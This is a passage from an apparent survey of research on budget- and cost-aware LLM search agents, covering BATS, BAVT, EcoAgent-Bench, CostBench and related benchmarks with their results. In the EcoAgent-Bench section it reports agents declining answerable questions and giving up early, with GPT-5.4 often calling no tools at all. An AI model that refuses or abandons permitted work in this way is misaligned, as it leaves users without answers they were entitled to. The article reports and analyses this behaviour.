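The model may therefore continue with a half-finished lead when 60 calls remain but pivot from the same lead when 5 remain. It judges whether the budget is sufficient, with no formula for the decision. When it pivots, it summarizes what it found and why the attempt failed, and this summary replaces the full record in the next attempt. The process ends when either tool reaches its cap, and a model then picks the best stored answer.

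With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 100 calls, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. It also raised accuracy from 31.5% to 46.0% on BrowseComp-ZH and from 20.5% to 27.0% on HLE-Search. The gains were similar with Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Ablations by Liu and colleagues, which removed parts of BATS, show where its 12-point gain on BrowseComp comes from. The tracker alone accounts for 2 points. Planning and verification add about 4 more, for a score of 18.7%, if BATS stops at its first verified answer. The remaining 6 points come from starting new attempts until the budget runs out, so about half of the improvement depends on calls that the plain agent would have left unused. BATS ran 87 searches per question, six times as many as the plain agent, and cost about $1.10, eleven times as much.

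The new attempts are more useful than plain repetition. On BrowseComp-ZH, a version of BATS that stopped at its first verified answer got over 37% of questions right at about 23 cents per question. Running the plain agent several times and taking the most common answer cost more than 50 cents per question for comparable accuracy.

Verification mattered more than planning on BrowseComp, but less on BrowseComp-ZH. On BrowseComp, the early-stopping version's score fell from 18.7% to 15.4% without verification and to 17.0% without planning. On BrowseComp-ZH, it fell from 39.1% to 37.7% without verification and to 34.6% without planning. None of the ablations kept both parts while hiding the budget, so a version of BATS that plans, checks its answers and tries again without seeing its remaining budget might do nearly as well.

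### The overhead of BATS

This planning and checking produces a lot of text. In the priced-API experiment by Liu and colleagues, the INTENT team, BATS used by far the most tokens of any method. With GPT-5 nano, it also took ten times as long per task as an agent without price information.

Small models benefit less from the instructions. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran BATS on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and a budget of five searches. BATS averaged 20% to 26% correct over seven sets of questions, while Search-o1, another method without extra training, averaged 27% to 35% with the same models. Five searches leave little room for the repeated attempts that produced half of BATS's gain on BrowseComp, and small models may also be worse at following its long instructions.

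### Letting the remaining budget steer the search

In BATS, the model decides what to change as its budget shrinks. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, have a program make this decision instead. Their method, budget-aware value tree search (BAVT), keeps several lines of inquiry open as branches of a tree and uses a formula to choose which one to extend.

After each step, the model that runs the agent also acts as a critic and scores how much closer the step has brought the agent to an answer, from −4 to +4 on a ten-point scale. The critic scores only this change because models tend to overrate their own work. The program adds the change to the branch's earlier score and divides by ten to give the branch a value *V* between 0.1 and 1. If *V* reaches 0.8, the program instructs the model to answer. If *V* has risen but is still below 0.8, the model continues along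 the branch. Otherwise, the model must try a different query.

The program picks the next branch at random, with odds that depend on the remaining budget. Let *r* be the share of the budget that is left. BAVT limits both calls and tokens, and *r* is whichever share is smaller. The chance of picking a branch is proportional to

*V*^(1/*r*)

Suppose one branch has a value of 0.6 and another 0.3. With the whole budget left, the exponent is 1 and the better branch is twice as likely to be picked, a chance of 67%. With half left, the exponent is 2 and the better branch is four times as likely to be picked, a chance of 80%. The chance rises to 94% with a quarter left and to 99.9% with a tenth left, so the search moves gradually from exploring several branches to finishing the best one. If the calls run out, or only 20% of the tokens remain, before the agent has produced any answer, the program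 selects the highest-valued branch and makes the model answer from the evidence collected there.

This is nearly the reverse of the advice in BATS, where a low remaining budget can be a reason to abandon the current approach. BATS relies on finding an alternative that needs fewer calls, while BAVT can return to a branch it has already explored. Even after finding an answer, BAVT usually keeps searching until the budget is gone, in case another branch has a better one.

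Li and colleagues tested BAVT on four sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, with caps of 5, 10 and 20 searches. They compared it with running an ordinary agent repeatedly until it had used the same budget, then taking the most common answer. With Qwen3-30B, BAVT did clearly better with 5 searches than repeated runs did with 20, averaging 38.6% correct against 29.3%. With GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, it did about as well with 5 searches as repeated runs did with 20 (33.8% against 33.4%). Repeated runs are a weak baseline at 5 searches, however, because each question needs several searches and there is hardly enough budget for a meaningful vote.

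The ablation used GPT-OSS-20B with 10 searches. Repeated runs got 26.8% right, and a tree that picked branches at random got 21.5%. Adding the critic's values to the tree raised accuracy to 30.9%, and adding the budget-dependent exponent raised it to 38.8%. But the exponent also makes the search greedier from the first call onward. Li and colleagues did not test a constant, higher exponent, so the gain may partly come from favoring good branches in general rather than from the shift as the budget shrinks.

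BAVT also comes with a proof that it will very probably produce an answer if its budget is large enough, though not necessarily a correct one. The proof assumes that some path exists on which the critic rates every step as progress.

Like INTENT's planning, the critic saves money only if calls are expensive compared with the extra tokens it uses. Li and colleagues assumed half a cent per search and cheap open models, so searches made up more than 90% of the cost. In the BrowseComp experiment, tokens made up most of the cost.

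*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared BATS and BAVT directly under very tight limits on both calls and output tokens, and counted any run that broke either limit as a failure. The percentages are averages for Qwen3-32B over four sets of questions.

| Calls and tokens allowed | BATS | BAVT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 call, 100 tokens | 2% | 10% |
| 2 calls, 200 tokens | 5% | 26% |
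| 2 calls, 300 tokens | 43% | 33% |
| 3 calls, 500 tokens | 47% | 41% |

BATS's score rose from 5% to 43% when it received 100 more tokens and no additional calls. Its searches were evidently good enough, but it counted its calls and not its tokens, and it wrote too much to stay within the lower token limit.

Fang and colleagues then built a controller on top of BAVT that chooses the kind of step as well as the branch. Before each step, a program estimates how much searching, splitting up the question or answering would help per unit of budget. It then lowers the estimates for searching and splitting by a penalty that grows as the budget shrinks. Across all their tests on three models, the share of exact answers was about 5 points higher than with BAVT and 11 points higher than with BATS. With a budget of 2 calls and 300 tokens, removing the penalty cut accuracy from 44% to 32%, about the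 same as BAVT alone.

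## Deciding whether one more search is worth its price

At each step of a long search, an agent chooses whether to look for more information or answer with what it already has. Two research teams isolated that choice in 2026, using tasks for which they could calculate the best decision and compare it with what agents did. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), who are not the EcoAgent-Bench team, gave models one budget to spread over 500 questions. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) reduced an agent's reward with every check it ran and tested whether it stopped at the right time.

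### Ten thousand dollars for 500 questions

For each question, the model writes a paragraph about something named in a real ChatGPT conversation, such as "National Guards" or the product code "CDA01". Just over half of the names have a Wikipedia page. The model can answer from memory or first run one Google search, which returns up to five titles, excerpts and links. GPT-4o then splits the answer into claims and checks them on the web, and the score is the share of claims that are correct.

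Wu and colleagues told the model in its instructions that it had $10,000 for all 500 questions, what a search cost, and how many questions it had answered and searches it had made so far. They varied the price of a search from $0 to $10,000. Up to $20, the budget covers a search for every question. At $100, it covers 100 searches, or one for every five questions. At $10,000, it covers only one.

In one version of the instructions, a program does this sum for the model and adds the result:

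searches remaining = (10,000 − price × searches made) / price, rounded down

In the other version, the model has to work it out. The budget is stated but not enforced in either version. Wu and colleagues recorded every search but counted only those the budget would have covered when calculating how much the searches improved the answers.

They report results for six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. When they could see the count, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 and Mistral 3.1 reacted only weakly to the price. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-30B-IT did worst, and often overspent even when a search cost more than $50. None of the six controlled its searching without the count.

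Part of this ranking probably reflects how often each model searches by default. When the instructions didn't mention money, GPT-OSS-120B searched on only 30% of the questions. At that rate, it would stay within budget at any price up to about $66, even if it ignored the price. Gemma searched on 92%, which would exceed the budget at any price above about $22.

The effect of the count is more informative, because the count adds only a subtraction and a division. Both are easy, but the models may never have attempted them. The instructions that Wu and colleagues print have the model give its decision before its justification, so unless it reasons before responding, it decides before it has calculated anything. The two reasoning models in the group kept closest to the budget. Qwen3-30B-IT, which is the same size as Qwen3-30B-A3B but responds without reasoning first, was among the worst. However,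 it also searched for 95% of the questions to begin with, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Which searches were worth making

A model limited to 100 searches should use them on the questions where they help most. Wu and colleagues measured how much a search helped by having each model answer every question twice, once from memory and once after a search, and taking the difference in score as the gain. The best plan for *K* searches is to use them on the *K* questions with the largest gains.

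Some searches make the answer worse. When asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the color from memory and got a perfect score. After a search returned pages about football clubs, it wrote mostly about Coventry City and scored 0.58.

The models' choices matched the best plan poorly. When the budget allowed only one search, GPT-OSS, Llama and Mistral sometimes used it on the question that would gain most, but a single right choice can be luck, and the match got much worse as the number of searches grew. When the instructions included costs, most models gained slightly less from their searches than when costs were left out, and Llama and Mistral gained much less.

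The models also chose badly when they had no budget limit. In a run with Perplexity's search engine, GPT-OSS-120B made 144 searches, of which 79 clearly improved the answer. It didn't search on another 94 questions where searching would have clearly improved the answer. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, searched on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85, the same as it scored without searching. Searching on the right 39% would have raised its score to 0.94.

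These comparisons are somewhat unfair because the best plan is chosen with hindsight. It uses the better of two graded answers to each question, so it benefits from chance differences between them. It is also based on the gains for all 500 questions, whereas a model sees one question at a time and must decide whether to save money for later ones. Still, a model that searches every time at $100 uses up its budget on the first 100 questions, which are no more likely than the rest to need a search.

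Wu and colleagues also trained a small program to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether the model's answer from memory would be poor. They then gave searches to the questions with the highest predicted need. With 200 searches available, this method beat the model's own choices by 2 to 5 points for five of the six models and tied for the sixth, GPT-OSS-120B. However, the program had an advantage because it could rank all the questions before any searches were used.

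Predicting whether a search would help proved harder than predicting whether the model needed help. For GPT-OSS-120B, the program could tell a question where the model needed help from one where it didn't 78% of the time, but could tell a question where a search would help from one where it wouldn't only 69% of the time. The benefit of a search also depends on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it, and the model can't determine either from knowledge of its own memory.

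### A prize in one of three boxes

Ding and colleagues began with a game whose best policy can be worked out in advance, a variant of the Pandora's box problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed in 1979. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one to see whether the prize is there. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the lower γ is, the more each check reduces the reward.

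Let *q* be the chance that the likeliest box holds the prize. Guessing that box earns *q* on average. Checking it first earns

γ × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *V*)

where *V* is the value of playing on as well as possible with the boxes that remain. The agent should do whichever earns more. It can calculate *V* in the same way for two boxes, and with only one box left the prize is certain.

Suppose the chances are 4% for box A, 68% for B and 28% for C, and the discount factor is 0.2. Guessing B immediately earns 0.68 on average. If the agent checks B first, it finds the prize 68% of the time and collects 0.2. In the other 32% of cases, C becomes 87.5% likely, and guessing it earns 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. Checking B first therefore earns 0.192 on average, so the agent should guess immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, checking B first earns about 0.86, so the agent should check. The two options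 break even at a factor of about 0.71.

Ding and colleagues also give a shortcut, which is to guess whenever *q* is greater than γ. In this example, the shortcut would move the switching point to 0.68. It is slightly inaccurate because it ignores the chance that the check fails and leaves the agent unsure.

Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, played 100 games with different probabilities and discount factors. Every version of the agent received the discount factor, but only some received the probabilities, and some had reasoning switched off.

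| Agent | Games that followed the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |

In transcripts of the example above, with a discount factor of 0.2, the agent with both the probabilities and time to reason goes through the same calculation and guesses B. Without the probabilities, it assumes that the boxes are equally likely, compares 0.333 for guessing with 0.133 for checking, and rightly decides to guess, but it can't tell which box to pick. With the probabilities but no reasoning, it checks A, the least likely box, then checks B, and finally guesses C, when the prize is worth only 0.04.

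The reasoning agent therefore weighed the price sensibly even when it didn't know the probabilities. Its score of 23% isn't evidence of bad judgment, since no player could reliably follow the best policy without that information.

### Answering from memory or looking it up

Outside a game, nobody hands the agent the odds. Ding and colleagues next used 1,000 questions from PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and let the agent either answer immediately or retrieve a document first. Retrieval multiplies the reward by a discount factor that varies between 0.1 and 0.65. The agent should retrieve if

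chance of being right after retrieval × γ ≥ chance of being right from memory

An agent that always retrieved got 57.8% of the questions right. At a discount factor of 0.5, retrieval is worth about 0.29, so the agent should answer from memory if it is more than 29% sure.

Every version of the agent received the discount factor and the typical chance of success after retrieval. The version that Ding and colleagues propose also received an estimate of its chance of answering from memory. They produced this estimate by asking the model how confident it was, then adjusting its reply using its record on other questions. Before the adjustment, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points, and afterward by 3. The model could answer only 22.6% of the questions from memory, so most of the original error must have been overconfidence.

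| Agent | Retrieved | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieves | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Chooses, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Chooses, reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Chooses, reasoning and estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Reasoning changed how often the agent retrieved, while the estimate mostly changed which questions it retrieved for. When Ding and colleagues plotted each decision against the agent's confidence and the discount factor, the agent with the estimate switched from answering to retrieving near the point the rule prescribes. The agent without it showed no clear pattern. But reward improved by only 0.010, which is small enough to be chance.

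### Testing a file before reading it

The third setting is closer to a coding agent's work. The agent must answer a question about a data file without knowing what character separates the columns, which kind of quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip the first row, though there are hints in the filename. It can use a test that reveals one of these details, or write code based on a guess and run it. Each test and each run reduces the reward, and a run reduces it by as much as half a test, one test, two tests or four.

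Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.77. An agent can run all three tests before any code, or it can run the code immediately on a guess and do the tests only if the code fails. If two runs reduce the reward as much as one test, running immediately is better as long as the guess has at least a 9% chance of being right. If one run reduces the reward as much as four tests, the guess needs at least a 35% chance. A good agent would therefore guess more often when each run reduces the reward less.

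Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on this task by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that earns more reward over many attempts. The model's average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.259, but it never learned to adjust to the price of a run and always ran tests before its first attempt at the code. In one transcript, the agent reasons that a ".tsv" file probably has tab-separated columns, but tests this anyway to be safe.

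A small program then predicted the format from the filename, with about 67% accuracy, and its probabilities were given to the agent. Having them raised the untrained agent's reward to 0.240. An agent that also had the probabilities during training earned 0.268, and it ran code first more often when runs cost little. It did significantly better than the ordinary trained agent when a run cost no more than one test. When a run cost as much as two or four tests, the two did equally well, because testing first is then a good habit.

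An agent that followed a fixed rule, always running code first with the most likely format, also did about as well as the trained agent with probabilities, except when a run cost as much as four tests.

Even with the probabilities, the agent could choose the wrong test. For a file called "must_eu.csv", the program gave the most likely separator an 85% chance of being right, the most likely quotation mark 59% and the most likely choice about the first row 61%. The chance that all three are right is about 30%, and a run costs as much as four tests, so the agent is right to test first. But it tests the quotation mark and the separator, which is the detail it is most sure of. Testing the quotation mark and the first row would have cost the same and left a 15% chance of an error instead of 39%. Ding and colleagues present this transcript as an example of cost-aware reasoning, and the agent does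 compare the costs correctly, but it doesn't work out which test would be most informative.

An agent can do worse with bad probabilities than with none. When Ding and colleagues replaced the program's predictions with equal odds for every format, the agent's reward fell to 0.251, slightly below that of the agent trained without predictions. When they supplied confidently wrong predictions, it fell to 0.203.

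### Where the error comes from

An agent that runs a search that isn't worth its price may have misjudged what it already knows, misjudged the price, or failed to weigh one against the other. The evidence that models misjudge their own knowledge is strong. Qwen3-8B's confidence was very inaccurate before Ding and colleagues corrected it. Wu and colleagues found that a model's answer to whether it needs help changes with the wording of the question, and that models sometimes search after saying they need no help. But correcting Qwen3-8B's confidence hardly raised the reward on PopQA, so misjudged knowledge can't be the only problem.

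Agents seem more likely to misjudge the price when they have to do more with it. Qwen3-8B handled a discount on its next step well, as long as it could reason first. The models with $10,000 had to turn a price into an allowance and make it last for 500 questions, and all six failed without a running count. Wu and colleagues didn't supply probabilities and Ding and colleagues didn't hide the price, so neither experiment can measure how much each error contributes.

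An agent can have all the information it needs and still fail to combine the two. In the box game, Qwen3-8B did no better with the probabilities but no reasoning than with reasoning but no probabilities. A good estimate of usefulness is also not enough by itself. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves that when tools differ in price, relevance scores cannot determine when to stop buying. The agent also has to compare the expected gain per unit of cost with a threshold.

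*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that judge their search results useless but keep searching. Telling them the cost of a call or the rule for stopping did not fix this, and agents given a budget stopped when it was about to run out, regardless of what they had found. Allowing agents to answer without evidence led to stopping too early. When a search tool failed three times and then recovered, one model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions. Every model did better when software enforced the stopping rule than when the model decided for itself.

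*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example of an agent that loses money by searching too long. The agent must choose one of 14 options and pays to inspect each. After a few inspections, it has found an option worth about 93, but it decides to look at a few more in case it is missing something better. It ends up inspecting all 14 for a total of 134, then chooses the option it had already found, for a net loss of about 41. After training, the model stops at eight inspections, which cost 27, and makes the same choice for a profit of 66. The six inspections it skips would have cost 107, more than the option was worth.

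## Choosing between cheap and expensive tools

When every search costs the same, an agent only has to decide whether to run another, but many agents must also choose between tools with different costs. They might search local files, search the web, pay for a research service that runs many searches, or ask a person. Escalation means moving from a cheap tool to an expensive one because the cheap one isn't enough. Agents need to escalate to complete the harder tasks, but escalating on every task wastes money.

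In August 2026, Wu and colleagues at the software company Atlassian published EcoAgent-Bench, which tests how well agents choose between cheap and expensive tools. Each of its 304 tasks comes with a price list and a budget. Depending on the task, the agent should use the cheap tool, use the expensive one, or stop. Agents that called the priced tools succeeded on 3.9% to 24.0% of the tasks. Some overspent on easy questions, and one spent little because it gave up early.

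### One price list, opposite decisions

The prices are in abstract units, not dollars:

| Tool | Price |
|---|---|
| Inspect a tool | 4 |
| Search the list of tools | 8 |
| Search local documents | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Search the web | 70 |
| Deep research | 260 |
| Ask a person for help | 520 |

Most of the questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two existing datasets whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Wu and colleagues turned the questions into four kinds of decision.

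| Situation | Tasks | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap searches cannot reach the answer | 115 | Pay for deep research |
| Cheap search results contain the answer | 72 | Answer from those results |
| The agent already has all the evidence | 107 | Run the cheap or the expensive model, depending on the question |
| The question has a false premise | 10 | Look for evidence, then decline to answer |

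For the 115 deep-research tasks, they moved one necessary fact to a source that only deep research can reach, and checked that no cheaper document contained the answer. For most of the model-choice tasks, they ran a small model three times on each question. If it was right every time, the small model was enough. If it failed every time and a stronger model usually succeeded, the task required the stronger model, which costs eight times as much.

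One deep-research task is to identify the comics brand that a song on a 1977 album refers to, with a budget of 480 units. A script that always uses deep research finds the answer, Marvel, for 322 units. GPT-5.4 made cheap searches of the local documents and the web, spent 228 units and gave up. That left it with 252 units, 8 short of the price of deep research, the one tool that could have answered the question.

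Another task is to identify who introduced a fourteenth-century notation system, with a budget of 90 units. A script that starts with cheap tools finds the answer, John Kukuzelis, in a local document and spends 82 units. The script that always uses deep research also answers correctly, but it fails the task because it spends 364.

### Why the score takes the worse of two groups

Wu and colleagues define the value of a run in terms of whether the answer is right, the total cost *C* and the budget *B*. A right answer earns a reward *R*, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of spending.

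- Right answer, within budget: *R* − λ*C*
- Wrong answer, within budget: −λ*C*
- Over budget: minus infinity

Suppose *R* is 1,000 and λ is 1. On the comics question, spending 322 to get the right answer leaves a net gain of 678. Giving up after spending 228 loses 228, while giving up at once loses nothing. If the right answer were worth only 300, giving up at once would be the best choice, because finding the answer would cost 322. Whether low spending is sensible therefore depends on the value of the answer.

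The main results use a simpler measure, strict success. An agent succeeds on a run if it answers correctly, consults the required evidence and stays within budget. Under this measure, an agent gains nothing by spending less than its budget. A correct answer from memory can also count as a failure, even though it would be the cheapest way to help a user.

Averaging strict success over all tasks favors agents that always escalate. Two scripts that did so scored 76.3% and 73.0%, because they failed only where the budget was too small for deep research. The scripts received the correct answer as soon as they reached a step that could supply it, so their scores reflect tool choice, not reasoning.

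Wu and colleagues split the tasks into two groups to expose such habits. The upgrade group contains the 115 deep-research tasks and the 107 model-choice tasks, and the saving group contains the 72 cheap-search tasks and the 10 false-premise tasks. An agent's economic-consistency score is its success rate on the group where it does worse. The two scripts got 100% on the upgrade group but 12.2% and 0% on the saving group, so the lower rates are their scores.

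The score still doesn't penalize agents for buying the expensive model when the cheap one is enough. The cheap model was enough for 53 of the 222 tasks in the upgrade group, yet scripts that always chose the expensive option passed all of them. All the main model-choice tasks have the same budget, so that agents can't infer the right model from its size. That budget covers the expensive model, so an agent that always buys it can still pass.

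### Overspending and giving up

Three models attempted the tasks by calling the priced tools, with at most ten turns per task. Nothing blocked them from going over budget. The last column shows the mean cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeeded.

| Model | Strict success | Upgrade group | Saving group | Mean cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 24.0% | 30% | 7% | 207 | about 860 |
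| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 22% | 6% | 268 | about 1,540 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4% | 5% | 97 | about 2,490 |

On the 72 tasks that cheap evidence could solve, Sonnet exceeded the unenforced budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99%. Expensive purchases were not the main cause. In a separate test of the same tasks with a budget of 90 units, Sonnet never bought deep research and Gemini bought it once, but they spent an average of 122 and 116 units. Reading one or two documents too many would account for the average overrun.

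The budget of 90 may also be harder to keep to than the label "cheap" suggests. A web search and a local search together cost 88, which leaves too little to read a document. The script that starts with cheap tools succeeded on only 34% of the saving group, even though it was given the answer once it reached the right step.

GPT-5.4 spent less than half as much per task as Sonnet, but its cost per success was nearly three times as high because it succeeded so rarely. It declined to answer 47% of the answerable questions, citing a lack of evidence. It never bought deep research on the 115 tasks that required it, and it declined to answer 45 of those tasks. On the cheap-search tasks, it often guessed from memory, and only 25% of its answers were right even by a lenient count.

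A low bill is evidence of economy only if the agent also solves the tasks, because an agent that stops before doing the work will always look cheap. If a report listed only costs, GPT-5.4 would look like the most economical of the three. Agents that spend a lot can also give up. Gemini spent the most and declined to answer 59% of the answerable questions.

### The same tasks with larger budgets

Wu and colleagues tested whether agents respond to a budget by giving them the same tasks with three different budgets. They first tested GPT-5.4 on the 115 tasks that required deep research. Reaching the answer takes about 322 units, so only the two larger budgets were enough.

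| Budget | Enough for the full route? | Tasks where GPT-5.4 used deep research |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | no | 0 of 115 |
| 370 | yes | 1 of 115 |
| 644 | yes | 3 of 115 |

GPT-5.4 was right not to buy deep research with a budget of 202 units, but it hardly changed its behavior when the budget was three times as large. In 64% to 79% of the runs, depending on the budget, it called no tools at all, so it could hardly have learned that the cheap evidence was insufficient. It therefore failed mainly by not searching at all, and less by not escalating after a failed search.

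Wu and colleagues then tested all three models on the 72 tasks for which cheap evidence was enough. Each cell shows the mean cost and then the share of tasks in which the model bought deep research.

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34; 0% | 122; 0% | 116; 1.4% |
| 240 | 62; 0% | 161; 0% | 191; 1.4% |
| 480 | 90; 0% | 191; 1.4% | 248; 19.4% |

All three models spent more when they had larger budgets, although the questions were the same and the cheap results still contained the answers. Gemini used deep research on 1 task with a budget of 240 and on 14 tasks with a budget of 480, the first budget that covered the tool's price of 260. Gemini seemed to take the budget into account, but it spent the extra money on a tool it didn't need.

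These tests are incomplete for Sonnet and Gemini, because Wu and colleagues did not vary the budget for them on tasks that required deep research. A larger budget might have led Gemini to buy more deep research on those tasks too, where it would have helped. If so, Gemini's purchases would depend on the money available rather than on whether the evidence was sufficient.

Models may differ in how readily they escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested when models hand a decision to a person and found large differences that neither size nor design could predict. The escalation thresholds of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini differed by 38 percentage points. Stating the costs and letting the models think at length brought their choices close to optimal. However, the tasks were yes-or-no predictions, so a model only had to weigh the risk of a mistake against the cost of asking a person. In EcoAgent-Bench,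 an agent must also find out what the cheap evidence contains and keep enough money for the next step.

### Limits of the EcoAgent-Bench results

The prices are invented, and Wu and colleagues deliberately kept the gaps between them small so that agents could afford to escalate on some tasks. They recalculated the costs 50,000 times for each kind of decision, changing the prices randomly. When each price could double or halve, the intended route never switched between being the cheaper and the more expensive one. This supports the ranking of the routes, but it doesn't show how agents would behave with real prices, because the agents saw only the original ones.

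Each model attempted each task once in the main test and once at each budget in the budget tests. The difference between GPT-5.4's one and three purchases could therefore be due to chance, but chance cannot explain its near-total avoidance of deep research. A language model graded most of the answers. A human reviewer checked 96 grades and disagreed with 8, each time rejecting an answer the model had accepted, so the true success rates are probably somewhat lower. Ten false-premise tasks are too few to show whether agents can recognize a hopeless task.

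Four other agents did much better, but their results are weak evidence about spending. These were versions of the coding programs Claude Code and Codex, which worked in folders of files and succeeded on 54% to 65% of the tasks. They had a different price list. Wu and colleagues did not record which priced actions these agents took, but calculated a cost afterward from the running time and the number of files changed. The agents never saw this figure, and every run stayed under its limit, so the success rates measure only whether the answers were right.

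### Finding the cheapest plan

Many of the difficulties in EcoAgent-Bench come from uncertainty about what a tool will return. CostBench, which Liu, Qian and colleagues published in November 2025, removes most of that uncertainty. Every plan reaches the same answer, the agent knows all the prices, and a program can calculate which plan is cheapest.

The 381 test requests are travel tasks, such as choosing a destination, a hotel or a restaurant. Each task is a fixed chain of steps: record the traveler's preferences, search for candidates, filter them one or more times and select one. Each step needs the output of the one before, so an agent can't skip ahead by guessing. A single step costs between 15 and 25 units, drawn at random for each request. A bundle of consecutive steps costs the sum of its parts plus a small random amount, which may be negative.

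Suppose three steps cost 20, 18 and 22 units. A bundle of the first two costs 37.9, and a bundle of the last two costs 40.1. The agent should buy the first bundle and then the third step, for a total of 59.9. Buying each step separately costs 60, and buying the first step and then the second bundle costs 60.1.

Liu, Qian and colleagues find the cheapest plan with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. Each point in the network is a set of results the agent could have obtained so far, and each tool call is a link to another point, with the call's price as its length. If two plans cost the same, the method picks the one with fewer calls.

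Longer tasks are harder because the number of plans grows exponentially. There are 2^(*n*−1) ways to divide a chain of *n* steps into single steps and bundles. CostBench excludes the bundle that would complete the whole task in one call, which leaves 15 plans for five steps and 127 for eight.

The next table shows how often a model followed the cheapest plan exactly. The last two columns give average overspending on five-step tasks, first for all completed runs, then excluding runs in which the agent repeated a successful call or kept buying after it had finished. The simple rule always picks the tool with the lowest price per step.

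| Model | Cheapest plan, 5 steps | Cheapest plan, 8 steps | Overspending | Without redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8% | not reported | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | not reported | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Simple rule | 10.8% | 3.4% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

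On a five-step plan costing about 100 units, GPT-4o overspent by little more than 1%, even though it found the cheapest plan in only 13.7% of tasks. The simple rule overspent by about 0.25%. The prices of competing plans are so close that a model can fail the exact-match test and still overspend very little. For several models, most of the overspending came from redundant calls. Preventing this agent from buying the same step twice would therefore save more than improving its choice of bundles.

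Liu, Qian and colleagues instructed the models to list every possible plan, add up the prices and pick the lowest total. Models that listed a larger share of the plans tended to do better, and this share fell as tasks grew longer. When the random part of the bundle prices was increased, the models found the cheapest plan more often. The researchers conclude that larger price differences let a model identify the best plan without calculating every total. The models therefore took prices into account but often failed to complete the comparison.

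An ordinary program can easily complete the CostBench task. Liu, Qian and colleagues argue that such a program can't replace an agent, because it can't interpret a traveler's vague request. But the request affects only the first stage, where the agent records the traveler's preferences, so an agent could interpret the request and leave the choice of bundles to a program. In *Feasible is Not Enough*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a dedicated planning method, TOPT, improved the optimality of tool plans by 66% on their own benchmark.

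### When prices or tools change midway

Liu and colleagues, the INTENT team, had changed prices on StableToolBench before a task began, but Liu, Qian and colleagues, the CostBench team, also changed conditions while the agent was working. There were four kinds of change:

- **A tool fails.** The tool the agent tries to call becomes unavailable, and the agent receives an error message.
- **The traveler's preferences change.** The agent receives a message with the new request.
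- **All prices change.** The tool descriptions show the new prices, but no message points them out.
- **Some bundles disappear.** The agent receives no message about this either.

Price changes hurt the agents' performance most. On five-step tasks, GPT-5 followed the cheapest plan about 20 percentage points less often after a price change, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 points less often. A failed tool lowered both rates by only about 5 to 10 points. On seven-step tasks, Gemini's rate fell from around 45% to about 10% after three price changes.

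Liu, Qian and colleagues suspect that the models often don't notice new prices, even though their instructions tell them to check for changes at every step. A failed tool altered the cheapest plan more than a price change did, but it came with a message. A price change also creates more work, because it makes every total the agent has calculated out of date, while a failed tool only removes the plans that use it. An experiment that announced the price changes could separate these explanations, but CostBench does not include one.

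Removing bundles had a less consistent effect. Having fewer options can force the agent to change its plan, but it also leaves fewer plans to compare.

### Investing in a reusable tool

An agent that writes code can solve each problem individually, or invest more up front in a script that will solve similar problems later. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested how well agents make this choice. In a simple game about colored balls, the agents waited for evidence before investing, but when they had to write real scripts, they nearly always invested too early.

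In each of 24 sessions, the agent sees 60 items of eight types and can invest in at most three types. Once it has invested in a type, it gets a point for that item and every later one of the same type. Three common types make up about 85% of the items and appear roughly 13 to 23 times each. The other five appear one to six times each. The agent knows that there are eight types but not how common they are. Every session has at least one rare type among its first three items, so an agent that immediately invests in each new type it sees wastes part of its budget.

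A good strategy is to pass on a type when it first appears and invest when it appears again. Waiting loses one point, while a wasted investment can lose about 15. In these sessions, the strategy averages 43.0 points, compared with 34.6 for investing the first time a type appears.

Wang and Xu presented the same sequences in four ways. In the simplest, the items are colored balls and the agent says whether it will keep or pass. In the second, the items are math problems, but the agent still only claims or skips a type. The third requires code with each claim, although the agent earns points even if the code doesn't work. In the fourth, the agent writes scripts, runs them and reuses them. The table shows the share of each model's investments that it made the first time it saw a type.

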